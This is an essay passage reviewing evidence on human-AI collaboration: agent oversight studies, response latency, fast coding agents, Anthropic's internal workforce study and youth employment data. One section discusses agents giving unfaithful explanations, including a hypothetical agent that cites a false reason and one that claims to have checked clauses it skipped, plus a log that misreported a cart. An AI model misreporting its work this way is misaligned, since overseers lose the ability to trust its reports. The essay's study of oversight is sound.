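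The problem was also unusually well suited to an AI. It has an exact statement, and the proof exists in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so nobody had to judge whether the answer was good. The site that hosts the paper labels each contribution by how well people understand it, and the label for this one is "some parts". Narayanan argues that human understanding is part of the purpose of science, and he predicts new jobs for people who extract it from AI solutions. This proof leaves work of that kind to do, but the work comes after the discovery and did not improve it.

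Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, got a very different result when it tested models on its own office work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Staff graded the work by hand, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% while Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in a system that has to check its own work.

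The group's previous round, a month earlier, used 11 tasks ranging from graphic design to short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that they wanted to judge AI by the standards they apply to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round, both averaging 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, the next version of Fable closed about half of the remaining gap.

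Neither example tests synergy, because nobody measured how a person and an AI perform together, but they do suggest where to look for it. Cases like the 24 that only the person gets right have probably disappeared in some mathematics, and are still common where the job includes deciding what is worth saying. In work like Epoch's, they may become rarer every few months.

Programmers already divide their work in roughly this way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made most of the decisions about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work the agent did per instruction. This may be because experts bring tasks that are easier to hand over. Anthropic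 is also studying its own product. But if expertise does cause the difference, it becomes more valuable as the agent takes on more of the execution.

### Co-superintelligence

Narayanan closed the keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul on 9 July with his answer to improving AI, which he calls "co-superintelligence". He claims that learning and tools limit human performance in most tasks far more than biology does. A visitor from the ancient past would find modern people superintelligent, though modern brains are no better. AI is another tool, so better AI also makes people more capable. He therefore expects a race between people who use AI and AI systems that act alone, and thinks the people can win. He adds that some tasks, such as forecasting the exact weather a year ahead, have limits that no intelligence can pass.

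The premise about tools is sound, but it is not enough to support the conclusion. If the person has the same AI as her autonomous competitor, she can always match it by accepting everything the AI produces. To win, she must improve the AI's work often enough to make up for the times she makes it worse. That is the condition for positive synergy when the AI alone outperforms the person alone, and the average pair in *AutoAnalysis* does not achieve synergy.

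Narayanan thinks people will improve on what AI does alone by steering it. As AI takes over tasks with checkable answers, he expects people to put less effort into building systems and more into evaluating them. He suggests that about half the papers at a conference like the one in Seoul might be about evaluation. Epoch's finding that models score their own work too highly supports his view for now. He concedes that people may become unable to keep up in some distant future.

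The term is older than the keynote. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, written at Meta, Weston and Foerster (2025) argue that developers should train AI specifically to do research with people, from the first ideas to the experiments. They consider this safer and more achievable than AI that improves itself. Their proposal is closer to the engineering programme of the October essay because they want to change the AI, whereas much of Narayanan's advice in the keynote is about what AI users should do.

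He says, for example, that AI raises the floor (what it can do alone) without any effort from its users, but raises the ceiling (what people can do with it) only if they work at it. He spends about ten hours a week learning new subjects and trying new ways of working. An experiment that gives people an hour with an unfamiliar agent would miss whatever he gains from that. So a fair test of his claim would have to follow practised users for months and give the same tasks to the AI alone.

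## Tests of visible working steps and faster responses

Even the practised users Narayanan describes have to notice when an agent goes wrong and be present when it happens. Unger and Narayanan expect white-box agents to help users notice errors and fast agents to help them stay present. Researchers have started to test both ideas on users, in small experiments with mixed results.

### Three studies of an agent's trace

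In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) report three studies of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that some of them had helped to build. It already shows users its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. Users can edit the plan or take over the browser. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm with some experience of agents. Eight people took part in both the first and second studies.

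In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, then one of their own. Putting a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart went wrong in one of nine completed attempts, and listing every tuna appetizer on a recipe site went wrong in five of ten. The third task was to work out how much a family of four would save on four aquarium visits by buying annual passes, and ten of the twelve answers were wrong.

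In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. On a children's museum's website, which lists all its prices on one page, the agent instead assumed that the family lived in the state. It seems to have taken whichever path needed fewer clicks. Few users would think to look for an assumption like that in a long log.

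Participants found the log repetitive and hard to return to, so in the second study the researchers tried three shorter summaries that they wrote by hand. Participants saw a finished task and decided whether the agent's answer was correct. They could also answer that they had too little information, which the researchers accepted for some tasks.

| Summary | What it contains | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time |
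|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A short account with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each summary had its own three tasks, so the flowchart may have done badly partly because its tasks were harder. But the participants' explanations suggest another cause, since several who approved a wrong answer wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

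This is awkward for Unger and Narayanan, who want agents to learn from records of human work. In this study, one reason people gave for trusting wrong answers was that the steps resembled their own approach. An agent can go to the right website, open the right page and still copy the wrong number. But participants also used the process to find real errors, and some felt lost when the specification separated the facts from the steps. Participants went back to the full log eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation summary.

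For the third study, the researchers therefore attached the specification to the full log. Users could click on a requirement or an assumption to jump to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers from an agent running on GPT-5, four using the old log and four using the new interface. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

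| Measure | Old log | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all judgements | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time, errors caught | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence (1 to 7), all judgements | 4.2 | 4.6 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence, errors missed | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

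People who caught an error did so about 40 seconds sooner with the new interface, though the interval for that difference includes zero. People who missed an error were more confident with the new interface. This is the least welcome result and the only one whose interval excludes zero, though only just.

Accuracy rose from 73% with the old log to 77% with the new interface, or from 35 to 37 correct out of 48 judgements in each condition. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers in both conditions, so the improvement came entirely from accepting two more right answers, not from catching more mistakes.

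It would also have lost a useful warning. With the old log, reviewers' confidence averaged 5.0 when they approved a right answer and 3.6 when they approved a wrong one, so a manager could have asked for a second opinion whenever a reviewer seemed unsure. With the new interface, the averages were 4.7 and 4.8, so confidence no longer helped to tell good approvals from bad ones. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements may have contributed. These averages rest on eleven missed errors in each condition, so a larger study could easily change them.

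These results don't show that visible steps are useless, because participants had a log in both conditions and no group saw only the final answer. Because participants could use the web, many did the task themselves, which would have narrowed any difference between the interfaces. They also judged finished work, with no way to change a requirement or an assumption and have the agent act on the change. Three participants asked for this ability, which is what Unger and Narayanan mainly want from a white-box agent. People might catch no more errors by reading the steps but still get better results by steering the agent, especially when they have preferences that no answer key contains.

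### When the account is wrong

In the pizza task, one participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The participant believed the log, which listed three items added to the cart, but the cart in the browser contained two.

An engineer can prevent that kind of error, because software outside the model can record which pages an agent opened and what the cart contained afterwards. The agent's reasons are harder to record. A language model writes its explanation the same way it writes its answer, by producing plausible text. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes the computation behind the answer, and nothing guarantees that it does. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that explanations from generative AI may not be faithful, citing studies from 2023 and 2024 that include *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Miles Turpin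 and colleagues. Because of their age, these studies are poor evidence of how often current agents give unfaithful explanations.

Suppose the agent in the invented contract review strikes out a clause because most contracts it has learned from lack it, but cites paragraph 12 of the company's policy as its reason. The lawyer looks up paragraph 12, finds that it forbids the clause, and approves the change. The next year, the company deletes paragraph 12, but the agent keeps striking out the clause and gives a different reason. The lawyer's check showed that the change was justified but not why the agent made it, so it gave her no basis for predicting what the agent would do under a different policy.

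Faithfulness therefore matters less for some parts of a white-box agent than for others. A source or a calculation can support an answer whether or not the model relied on it, just as a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how its author thought of it. Faithfulness matters more for the agent's account of its method and its uncertainty, because the user can't compare that account with anything. If the agent reports that it compared every clause with the policy but skipped six, the document it hands over may look the same as if it had checked them all.

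A better display can't solve this. Suppose a reader relies on the trace alone. The share of failures she catches is then

share caught = share that the trace reveals × share of those that she notices

If the trace reveals 70% of an agent's failures and she notices 80% of those, she catches 56%. Even with a perfect interface that helped her notice every failure in the trace, she would still miss the other 30%. The researchers who wrote the summaries by hand faced the same limit, because they followed the agent's log even where it was false and ticked any requirement it wrongly reported as complete. A program that wrote the summaries would probably add its own mistakes.

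Developers would have to raise the first number. They could test several hundred tasks by changing a stated assumption in each, then publish how often the result changes as it should. A user can't do this for every job, since each test means running the job again.

### How long people will wait

Slow agents make oversight harder. In the first Magentic-UI study, eight of the twelve participants wanted to leave the agent running and do something else, largely because it was slow. They would then return to a long log, and one of them said a point missed at the time was hard to find later.

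The benefit of cutting a short delay is less clear. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people an assistant based on GPT-4o that waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before the first word of each reply. After that, the words appeared at the same speed for everyone. About half the participants did creative tasks, such as writing a slogan, and the rest did advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend considering becoming a full-time artist.

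The delay had no detectable effect on how often people wrote to the assistant, copied its text or started again. People sent more prompts on average in the creative tasks (6.2) than in the advice tasks (5.1). Those who waited 2 seconds rated the replies as less thoughtful (5.8 out of 7) than those who waited 9 or 20 seconds (both about 6.1). They also rated the replies as slightly less useful than the 9-second group did. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking.

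The same model wrote all the replies, so the longer wait made them seem better without improving them. This is a reason to be careful with user ratings, as with users' confidence after the green ticks. Tan and colleagues did not measure the quality of the finished work or test delays as long as the ones Unger and Narayanan have in mind. With six prompts per person, 20-second delays took up about two minutes of a typical 25-minute session, while 20-minute delays would have taken two hours.

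People seem less patient in live conversation. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), 31 of 54 participants preferred the virtual agent that replied after 1.5 seconds, and 33 disliked the one that took 6.5 seconds. If speed had made no difference, about 18 would have chosen each. A delay of about six seconds can therefore put people off in conversation, while one of twenty seconds makes little difference in a writing task, so there is no single target for "fast enough for real-time interaction".

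### A cook that moves too fast

An AI can also be too fast for its partner. Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez, in *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, used a version of the video game Overcooked, in which two players put onions in a pot, plate the soup and deliver it under time pressure. They trained an AI by having it play with copies of itself. In their first study, it acted at its native speed, once per frame. In the second, they kept its policy, the learned rule by which it chose each move, but made it pause between actions for intervals taken from recordings of human players.

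The researchers recruited 436 people online and kept the data of 300: 124 who played in pairs, 91 who played with the fast AI and 85 who played with the slowed one. Everyone played 20 rounds. The main measure divides the mixed team's deliveries by those of the better uniform team, whether two people or two AIs:

ratio = deliveries of person and AI ÷ deliveries of the better of the two uniform teams

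A ratio above 1 would mean positive synergy. The ratio was 0.13 with the fast AI and 0.75 with the slowed AI. In both studies, the mixed teams delivered fewer soups than teams of two people or two AIs.

The rise from 0.13 to 0.75 doesn't by itself show whether the mixed teams improved, because the pause also slowed the all-AI teams, which had been far ahead of everyone at native speed. Suppose, using invented figures, that two people deliver 10 soups, two fast AIs deliver 60, and a person with a fast AI delivers 8. The ratio is 8/60, or 0.13. If slowing the AI cuts the all-AI team to 10 soups and the mixed team to 7.5, the ratio rises to 0.75 even though the mixed team delivers less than before.

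Teams shared the work more evenly when the AI was slowed. A measure of evenness rose from 1.27 to 1.39, a difference of 0.73 standard deviations. With the fast AI, people did more than their share of all three jobs. With the slowed AI, the partners specialized, with the AI doing relatively more of the onions and people doing more of the plating and delivery. Roessling and colleagues conclude that matching the AI's pace to the person's improved coordination, though it did not make the pair better than two people working together.

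People did most of the work even though their AI partner could move much faster. This is probably because the AI had trained only with partners that made decisions as often as it did, a limitation the researchers acknowledge, so it had no experience with partners as slow as humans. An AI trained with slow partners might have been both fast and helpful.

Greater speed helped the AI work with a copy of itself but did not improve its cooperation with a person. This result is compatible with what Unger and Narayanan ask for, which is roughly human speed rather than maximum speed. But putting onions in a pot is very different from drafting a contract. The closest equivalent in office work is probably an agent that rewrites a shared document faster than its partner can read it.

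### Interaction models

The user studies measured how changes in timing affect people, while developers of faster systems mostly report that their systems work and how quickly they respond. These reports can show that a design is feasible, but not whether people work better with it.

The most ambitious such design appears in *Interaction Models* (2026) from Thinking Machines, a company founded in 2024 by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief. The company announced a research preview on 11 May. Much as Unger and Narayanan would five months later, it argued that AI laboratories treat autonomous work as the most important ability and leave people no room to take part. It quoted an Anthropic model card, in which Anthropic reported that some users found the model too slow when they worked with it "hands-on-keyboard", and that its coding abilities showed up better when it ran by itself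 for a long time. This is evidence from a developer that a model can be better at working alone than at working with a person.

Thinking Machines attributes the problem to turn-taking. An ordinary language model handles a conversation as a single sequence of alternating messages. It receives no input while the person is typing or speaking, and nothing new while it replies unless the person interrupts. Voice products hide this by using separate programs to detect when the speaker has stopped, turn speech into text and read the reply aloud. If someone says "book it for Tuesday", pauses to look at a calendar and adds "no, Wednesday", the program that detects the end of speech may already have ended the turn.

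An interaction model divides its streams of input and output into very short "micro-turns" and keeps taking in sound, video and text while it produces output. It can therefore wait through a pause, interrupt, translate while someone is still talking, or track how much time has passed. Thinking Machines trained its model to do this from the beginning, whereas most companies use separate software to add such abilities to a finished model.

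Quick replies leave little time for hard thinking. *Native Interaction Models* (2026), a technical walkthrough of the design, describes two models that split the work, which would let one keep up the conversation while the other spends longer on a problem. Thinking Machines says the system can search the web or build a visual display while it keeps talking and listening, then bring the results into the conversation. This doesn't make the slow work faster, but the person can add a requirement while a search is running, so the design could make some delegated work conversational again.

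Thinking Machines calls the preview's combination of intelligence and responsiveness state of the art. *Rethinking AI Interaction as Full Duplex*, a short summary of the announcement, gives the response time of the model, TML-Interaction-Small, as 0.40 seconds, faster than comparable models from OpenAI and Google. That is well below the 1.5 seconds that most people preferred in the virtual-agent study. The company criticises turn-taking only in general-purpose commercial models, and acknowledges that smaller or specialised ones, such as Moshi, work differently. Its demonstration videos show the system telling stories with people, commenting on their posture and searching as they talk. A viewer can't tell from these videos whether a person would plan a better trip or find more errors in a contract with this system than with an ordinary chatbot.

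Thinking Machines bases its theory on the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods which benefit from more computing power tend to overtake systems that people design by hand. The company infers that interaction has to be part of the model, and that larger models will then be both smarter and better collaborators. If so, progress in capability will also produce better partners, but only after somebody has done the separate work of building a model that can listen while it speaks. That supports Unger and Narayanan's claim that collaboration poses engineering problems of its own, though perhaps a company can solve them once and then improve collaboration by making models larger.

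### Cursor's fast coding model

Unger and Narayanan support their case for speed with a link to Cursor, most likely to *Composer*, the company's announcement of a fast coding agent. Willison (2025) noted the release the same day, 29 October 2025. Cursor had found with its autocomplete tool that developers often want the smartest model that is still quick enough to keep them "in the flow of coding". It trained Composer on realistic programming problems using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The training also encouraged the model to choose its tools efficiently, do several things at once where possible and leave out unnecessary replies.

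Cursor reports that Composer generated text four times as fast as similar models. The company tested quality on requests that its own engineers and researchers had made to agents, scoring the agent on correctness and on how well it followed the conventions of the existing code. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than Composer. In a talk published by AI Engineer, Cursor's Lee Robinson also placed Composer slightly below the best models of the time. Cursor wrote in its announcement that many colleagues had started to use Composer every day, but employees are likely to favor their own company's product, and nobody compared their work with that of colleagues who used a slower agent.

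A later version, Composer 2.5, has kept the same position. In July 2026 it scored 63.2% on Cursor's own benchmark, at an average of $0.55 per task. The top entry, Claude Fable 5 at its highest setting, scored 72.9% at $18.02 per task. Composer also took about half as many steps, 37 against 76. The table is good evidence that an agent can be much cheaper and only somewhat worse, but it doesn't report how much of the programmer's time each agent took.

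A rough calculation shows what would have to go in that column. Suppose, with invented times, that a fast agent takes 2 minutes per attempt and a slow one 8, that the programmer needs r minutes to review each attempt, and that she retries until one succeeds. If each try succeeds at the rate in Cursor's table, regardless of earlier failures, the average time per finished task is

fast agent: (2 + r) ÷ 0.632

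slow agent: (8 + r) ÷ 0.729

With a five-minute review, the fast agent needs about 11 minutes per task and the slow one about 18. The fast agent is quicker overall until a review takes about 37 minutes. Beyond that, the slow agent saves time because she has fewer failed attempts to read. Real retries favour the fast agent less than this, since a model that has failed once on a task is likely to fail on it again.

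The calculation also assumes that she recognises every failure. Participants in the third Magentic-UI study missed 11 of 24. If she did no better, out of 100 first attempts she would accept about 17 faulty results from the fast agent and about 12 from the slow one. A fast agent is therefore better to work with mainly where people can check its results quickly and reliably, which programmers can do when they have good tests but lawyers usually can't.

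## Workplace records, employment data and surveys

Cursor's table gives the number of steps an agent takes, but not how long it then waits for a programmer. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), who work on Anthropic's economics team, measured that wait among the AI company's staff in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. They drew on agent logs, output records, surveys, calendars and hiring records. They also interviewed 17 employees, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news summary by 华尔街见闻.

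### Anthropic's study of its own staff

By August 2026, the agents that Anthropic employees started and steered were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. In the research teams, the figure was 19 hours, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary. These figures exclude agents that run without anyone steering them.

The ratio is imprecise because agent hours seem to include waits of up to 30 minutes. According to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), Wilmers and colleagues took the running time of interactive sessions, left out waits of more than 30 minutes, and assumed that staff work 40 hours a week. Waiting for a person took up about 80% of the time in interactive sessions. If the ratio and the 80% figure describe the same sessions, the agents did between 1.2 hours of actual work per staff hour (if all the waits were short enough to be counted) and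 6 hours (if all were long enough to be left out).

Engineers committed code at about five times the rate of six months earlier, and sales staff and lawyers also got more work done. The Korean summary reports a comparison of 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who did not, and the adopters' code output rose a lot. But the engineers chose whether to adopt agents, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Staff deleted or reversed agent-written code no more often than code written by people. Wilmers and colleagues warn, however, that "more code does not necessarily mean better code", and bad code can survive for a while if nobody reads it.

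Given the 80% figure, faster agents would do fairly little to shorten sessions at Anthropic, although slow agents are the essay's second problem. In a 100-minute session, the agent works for 20 minutes and waits for 80. An agent twice as fast would save 10 minutes, while a person who answered twice as fast would save 40. Faster agents might still make it easier for a person to stay and pay attention.

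The waiting isn't necessarily a waste, however. Suppose an engineer runs five agents, each of which works for one minute and then needs one minute of her attention. If she takes them in turn, each agent works for one minute in every five and is idle 80% of the time, while she is always busy. She would get as much done with two agents, because her attention limits the output. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

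The burden on the engineer is easier to see. One engineer at Anthropic compared the agents to children who sound equally alarmed whether they are reporting a bleeding finger or a juice box that needs opening. Hochstein, who writes about software failures, relates this to a paper from more than twenty years ago by Gary Klein, David Woods and three others on what makes automation a "team player". One of their requirements was that an agent have a model of what the people around it are doing and intend to do. Without such a model, an agent can't tell whether its question is worth interrupting someone for.

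Anthropic's staff are trying both to make agents better colleagues and to have them ask people less often. They have built an agent that sorts other agents' requests, and in a year their written standing instructions for agents grew from a few hundred to 8,500. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) recommends that people keep a tally of what agents ask them and write a rule for everything they always approve. Fortin's company sells software for handling such approvals, but the advice is sensible. If an engineer approves 95 requests in 100 without a change, she could stop reviewing most of those 95 with little loss and have more time for the other five. The case for keeping people involved therefore depends on how often their answers change what the agent does, which waiting time doesn't measure.

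Anthropic's staff also have far more to read than they could get through. The study estimates how long an employee would need to read a week's output from their own agents, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results by department:

| Department | Reading time per week | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 hours | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 hours | 65% |
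| Finance and accounting | 43 hours | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 hours | 1,060% |

The last row amounts to more than six million words per person, which is more than anyone could read in the 168 hours of a week. Much of this output is presumably code and routine notes that nobody needs to read. Still, even a lawyer would need most of her week to read everything, so a white-box agent would have to be very selective.

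Staff now spend more of their effort on managing agents, which the study calls "meta-work". Its share of interactive sessions rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, and reached 29% in the infrastructure teams. Some news accounts misreported the 22% as a share of employees' time. The work includes writing specifications for groups of agents and giving agents performance reviews. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, describes a team that used to write short texts for the company's website. In the spring it handed the writing to AI and began writing prompts and tests for Claude. These are new tasks in the economists' sense, though a company that builds AI has unusually many of them.

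Unger and Narayanan want agents that show people how they work, but people at Anthropic have also had to make their own work visible to the agents. One employee kept getting requests for T-shirts and mugs because their name was on a months-old document about company merchandise. The study describes private messages and unrecorded meetings as "invisible, confusing, and discouraged in an AI-heavy workplace".

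The study found that junior staff's share of technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9% since early 2025, and their share of technical employees from 21% to 14%. In the company's April 2026 survey of managers, roughly one in three who lead machine-learning work and one in five who lead software work said AI had reduced their hiring. Managers now put more weight on judgement and autonomy, and less on technical expertise. Hochstein points out that senior engineers have to start as junior ones, so an industry that stops hiring juniors will eventually run out of senior engineers too.

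These are shares of a company that tripled in size in a year. Technical staff went from 61% to 56% of employees. If that covers roughly the same period, the number of junior technical employees rose by about 80% even as their share fell:

(3 × 0.56 × 0.14) ÷ (0.61 × 0.21) ≈ 1.8

Anthropic did not replace its junior engineers. It grew mostly by hiring people other than junior engineers, and a company that had stayed the same size would have had much less room to change its mix of staff gently. According to the study, the company's measures for its staff, such as stock ownership and transfers to new roles, do nothing for people it never hires.

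Anthropic calls itself a possible "leading indicator" for the economy. Its experience can show that a workplace with plentiful agents is feasible and what staff there complain about. It is a poor guide to how common such workplaces will become, because Anthropic's employees get new models first, own shares in the company and build the product they are using. Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier study of its engineers that they were in a privileged position. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the new study's motives and framing, since the company might list its shares as early as November. The study includes details that promotional material would probably have left out, such as the juice boxes and the missing junior staff, but reporting that agents do six times as many hours as people also helps to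 sell agents.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that Peter McCrory, who worked on the study, had reviewed 18 months of Anthropic's economic research and found no significant effect of AI on the American labour market as a whole so far. Unemployment was 4.2% in June.

### Young workers in the payroll data

Stable total employment can hide job losses in a small group, and the best-known evidence of this comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records for 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, at firms that appear in the data throughout the study period. The first version came out in August 2025, and the August 2026 revision uses data up to June 2026.

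They sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how far a language model could in principle speed up or take over the tasks. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose about 10% in the other three. If the first set had kept pace with the second, its employment would now be 110% of the starting level, but it is 89%. The gap is therefore

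1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 19%

The same measure gave 15% with data through July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, which matches what Anthropic says about itself.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find an 18-point shortfall in young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, compared with the least exposed fifth. They don't claim that AI caused it, and their own checks give reasons for doubt. The shortfall is unchanged when they allow for interest rates and slightly smaller when they allow for remote work. But when they allow for the share of graduates in each occupation, it halves to 9 points and is only marginally significant. Something else might have hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. Or AI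 might be best at what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect they are trying to measure.

Timing is another difficulty, since *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) puts the start of the decline before the chatbot's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree that exposed jobs boomed in the pandemic and were already losing ground by 2022. They calculate that the relative position of young people in exposed jobs has dropped about 30 points since mid-2020, and that 13 of those points reversed the boom. The other 17 came after the boom had ended, so a return to normal can't explain them.

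The most serious doubt is whether the gap is as large outside ADP's clients. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but 2.2 points in a national Census Bureau survey, with an interval that includes zero. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) trace the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to changes in how the bureau weights its survey. The 19% figure therefore describes the kind of firm that uses ADP, which tends to be large, and the national figure may be much smaller.

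### How the study separates automation from augmentation

The revision still finds the losses in occupations where AI automates work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish automation from augmentation using the Anthropic Economic Index, in which Claude classifies samples of its own conversations. A conversation counts as augmentation if the user learns something, works through a task in several rounds or gets feedback, and as automation if the user hands the task over. The index matches conversations to tasks and tasks to occupations, which gives each occupation an automation share and an augmentation share.

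They then estimate how employment changed for each standard deviation by which an occupation exceeds the average on one share, holding the other share and overall use constant. They ran this with the index of March 2025 and again with three later editions:

| Age | Automation, March 2025 | Automation, later | Augmentation, March 2025 | Augmentation, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8% | −8.4% | +1.6% | −1.0% |
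| 26–30 | −3.6% | −4.1% | +1.0% | −0.2% |
| 41–49 | −0.8% | −0.8% | +2.4% | +2.4% |
| 50+ | −0.6% | −0.4% | +1.5% | +1.4% |

Of these figures, only the automation losses of the two younger groups and the augmentation gains of the two older ones are statistically distinguishable from zero. Automation is associated with large losses for people in their early twenties, while augmentation is associated with small gains for people over 40 and no detectable change for the young. These results don't support the hope that collaborative AI will bring back entry-level jobs.

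The labels classify conversations with Claude, so they don't show what happens to the user's job. If a programmer tells Claude to fix a fault and then tests the result, the index records automation, although she still has her job and may be better at it. Talking through a design with Claude counts as augmentation, even if it lets her do the work of two people and her firm may then decide not to hire the second. The labels are also based on conversations with Claude, while the employment figures come from ADP's clients, so the firms that stopped hiring may not have used AI in the way the labels suggest.

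Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) treated an edition of the index as evidence that AI was mostly helping people do their jobs. In that edition, Anthropic classified 52% of conversations on its website in November 2025 as augmentation and 45% as automation. Automation had been ahead in the previous edition. Anthropic suspects that new features, such as memory that lasts between conversations, moved people towards working with Claude in several rounds. If so, product design can change how people use the same kind of model within months, which slightly supports Unger and Narayanan's claim that the direction is a choice. But automation still dominates when businesses connect their own software to Claude.

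The table doesn't show whether design caused the losses. Junior work may be easier to hand over to AI however the product is designed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that AI may replace codified knowledge, which people can learn from books, and complement tacit knowledge, which they pick up through practice. Experienced workers have done better in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge, even after adjusting for education. This fits Brynjolfsson's earlier argument that workers have more bargaining power while their knowledge stays in their heads.

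### Evidence from other countries

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment. It also cites a British study in which firms highly exposed to AI had slowed their hiring, especially for junior posts. Together, the studies suggest that AI is more likely to hurt beginners' job prospects than to cause a general loss of jobs. They are much less informative about whether AI is automating or augmenting work, because measures of exposure don't distinguish between the two.

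### What workers want

For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked workers whether they would rather have AI work with them on a task or take it over, which employment records can't show. They surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks from the Labor Department's occupational database. Each worker rated tasks from their own job, after answering questions about how much they enjoyed the task and whether they feared losing work. AI experts judged how far agents could do the same tasks.

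Workers favoured automating 46% of the tasks. Their most common reason was that it would free time for more valuable work, and they were keenest to hand over repetitive tasks. They also rated how much human involvement they wanted, on a five-point scale from an agent that does everything to a task that depends on the person throughout. The midpoint, an equal partnership, was the most common preference in 47 of the 104 occupations. Workers tended to want more human involvement than the experts thought necessary.

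Both sides of the argument can use these answers. Many workers evidently want to work in partnership with AI, and the survey found that many start-ups were building agents for tasks that workers did not want automated. But workers would gladly hand over nearly half of their tasks, so a programme that made every task collaborative would annoy the people it was meant to help. The answers date from early 2025, before most of the respondents could have used a capable agent. The survey is also not independent of the agenda's other support, since Brynjolfsson co-wrote it and its lead author also led the work on Collaborative Gym.

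Employers decide which AI tools to buy, and they may not want what their workers want. An employee may want AI as an equal partner on a task that the firm would rather not pay anyone to do.

### Companies that turned back

Unger and Narayanan say that a small but growing number of businesses are turning away from full automation after disappointments. The usual example is Klarna, the Swedish payments company. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of service, and that Klarna was recruiting people again so that customers could always reach one. But by November 2025 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents. The company had added people for the difficult cases while automating more of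 the rest, so it seems to have divided the work between people and AI rather than retreated from automation.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia is a clearer case. In mid-2025 it decided to cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot. The union objected that calls were increasing and that managers were having to answer the phones. In August, Bloomberg reported that the bank had reversed the decision and admitted it had misjudged whether it needed the roles. But the bank kept its staff because the bot did not do enough, not because it had found a better way for staff and bot to work together.

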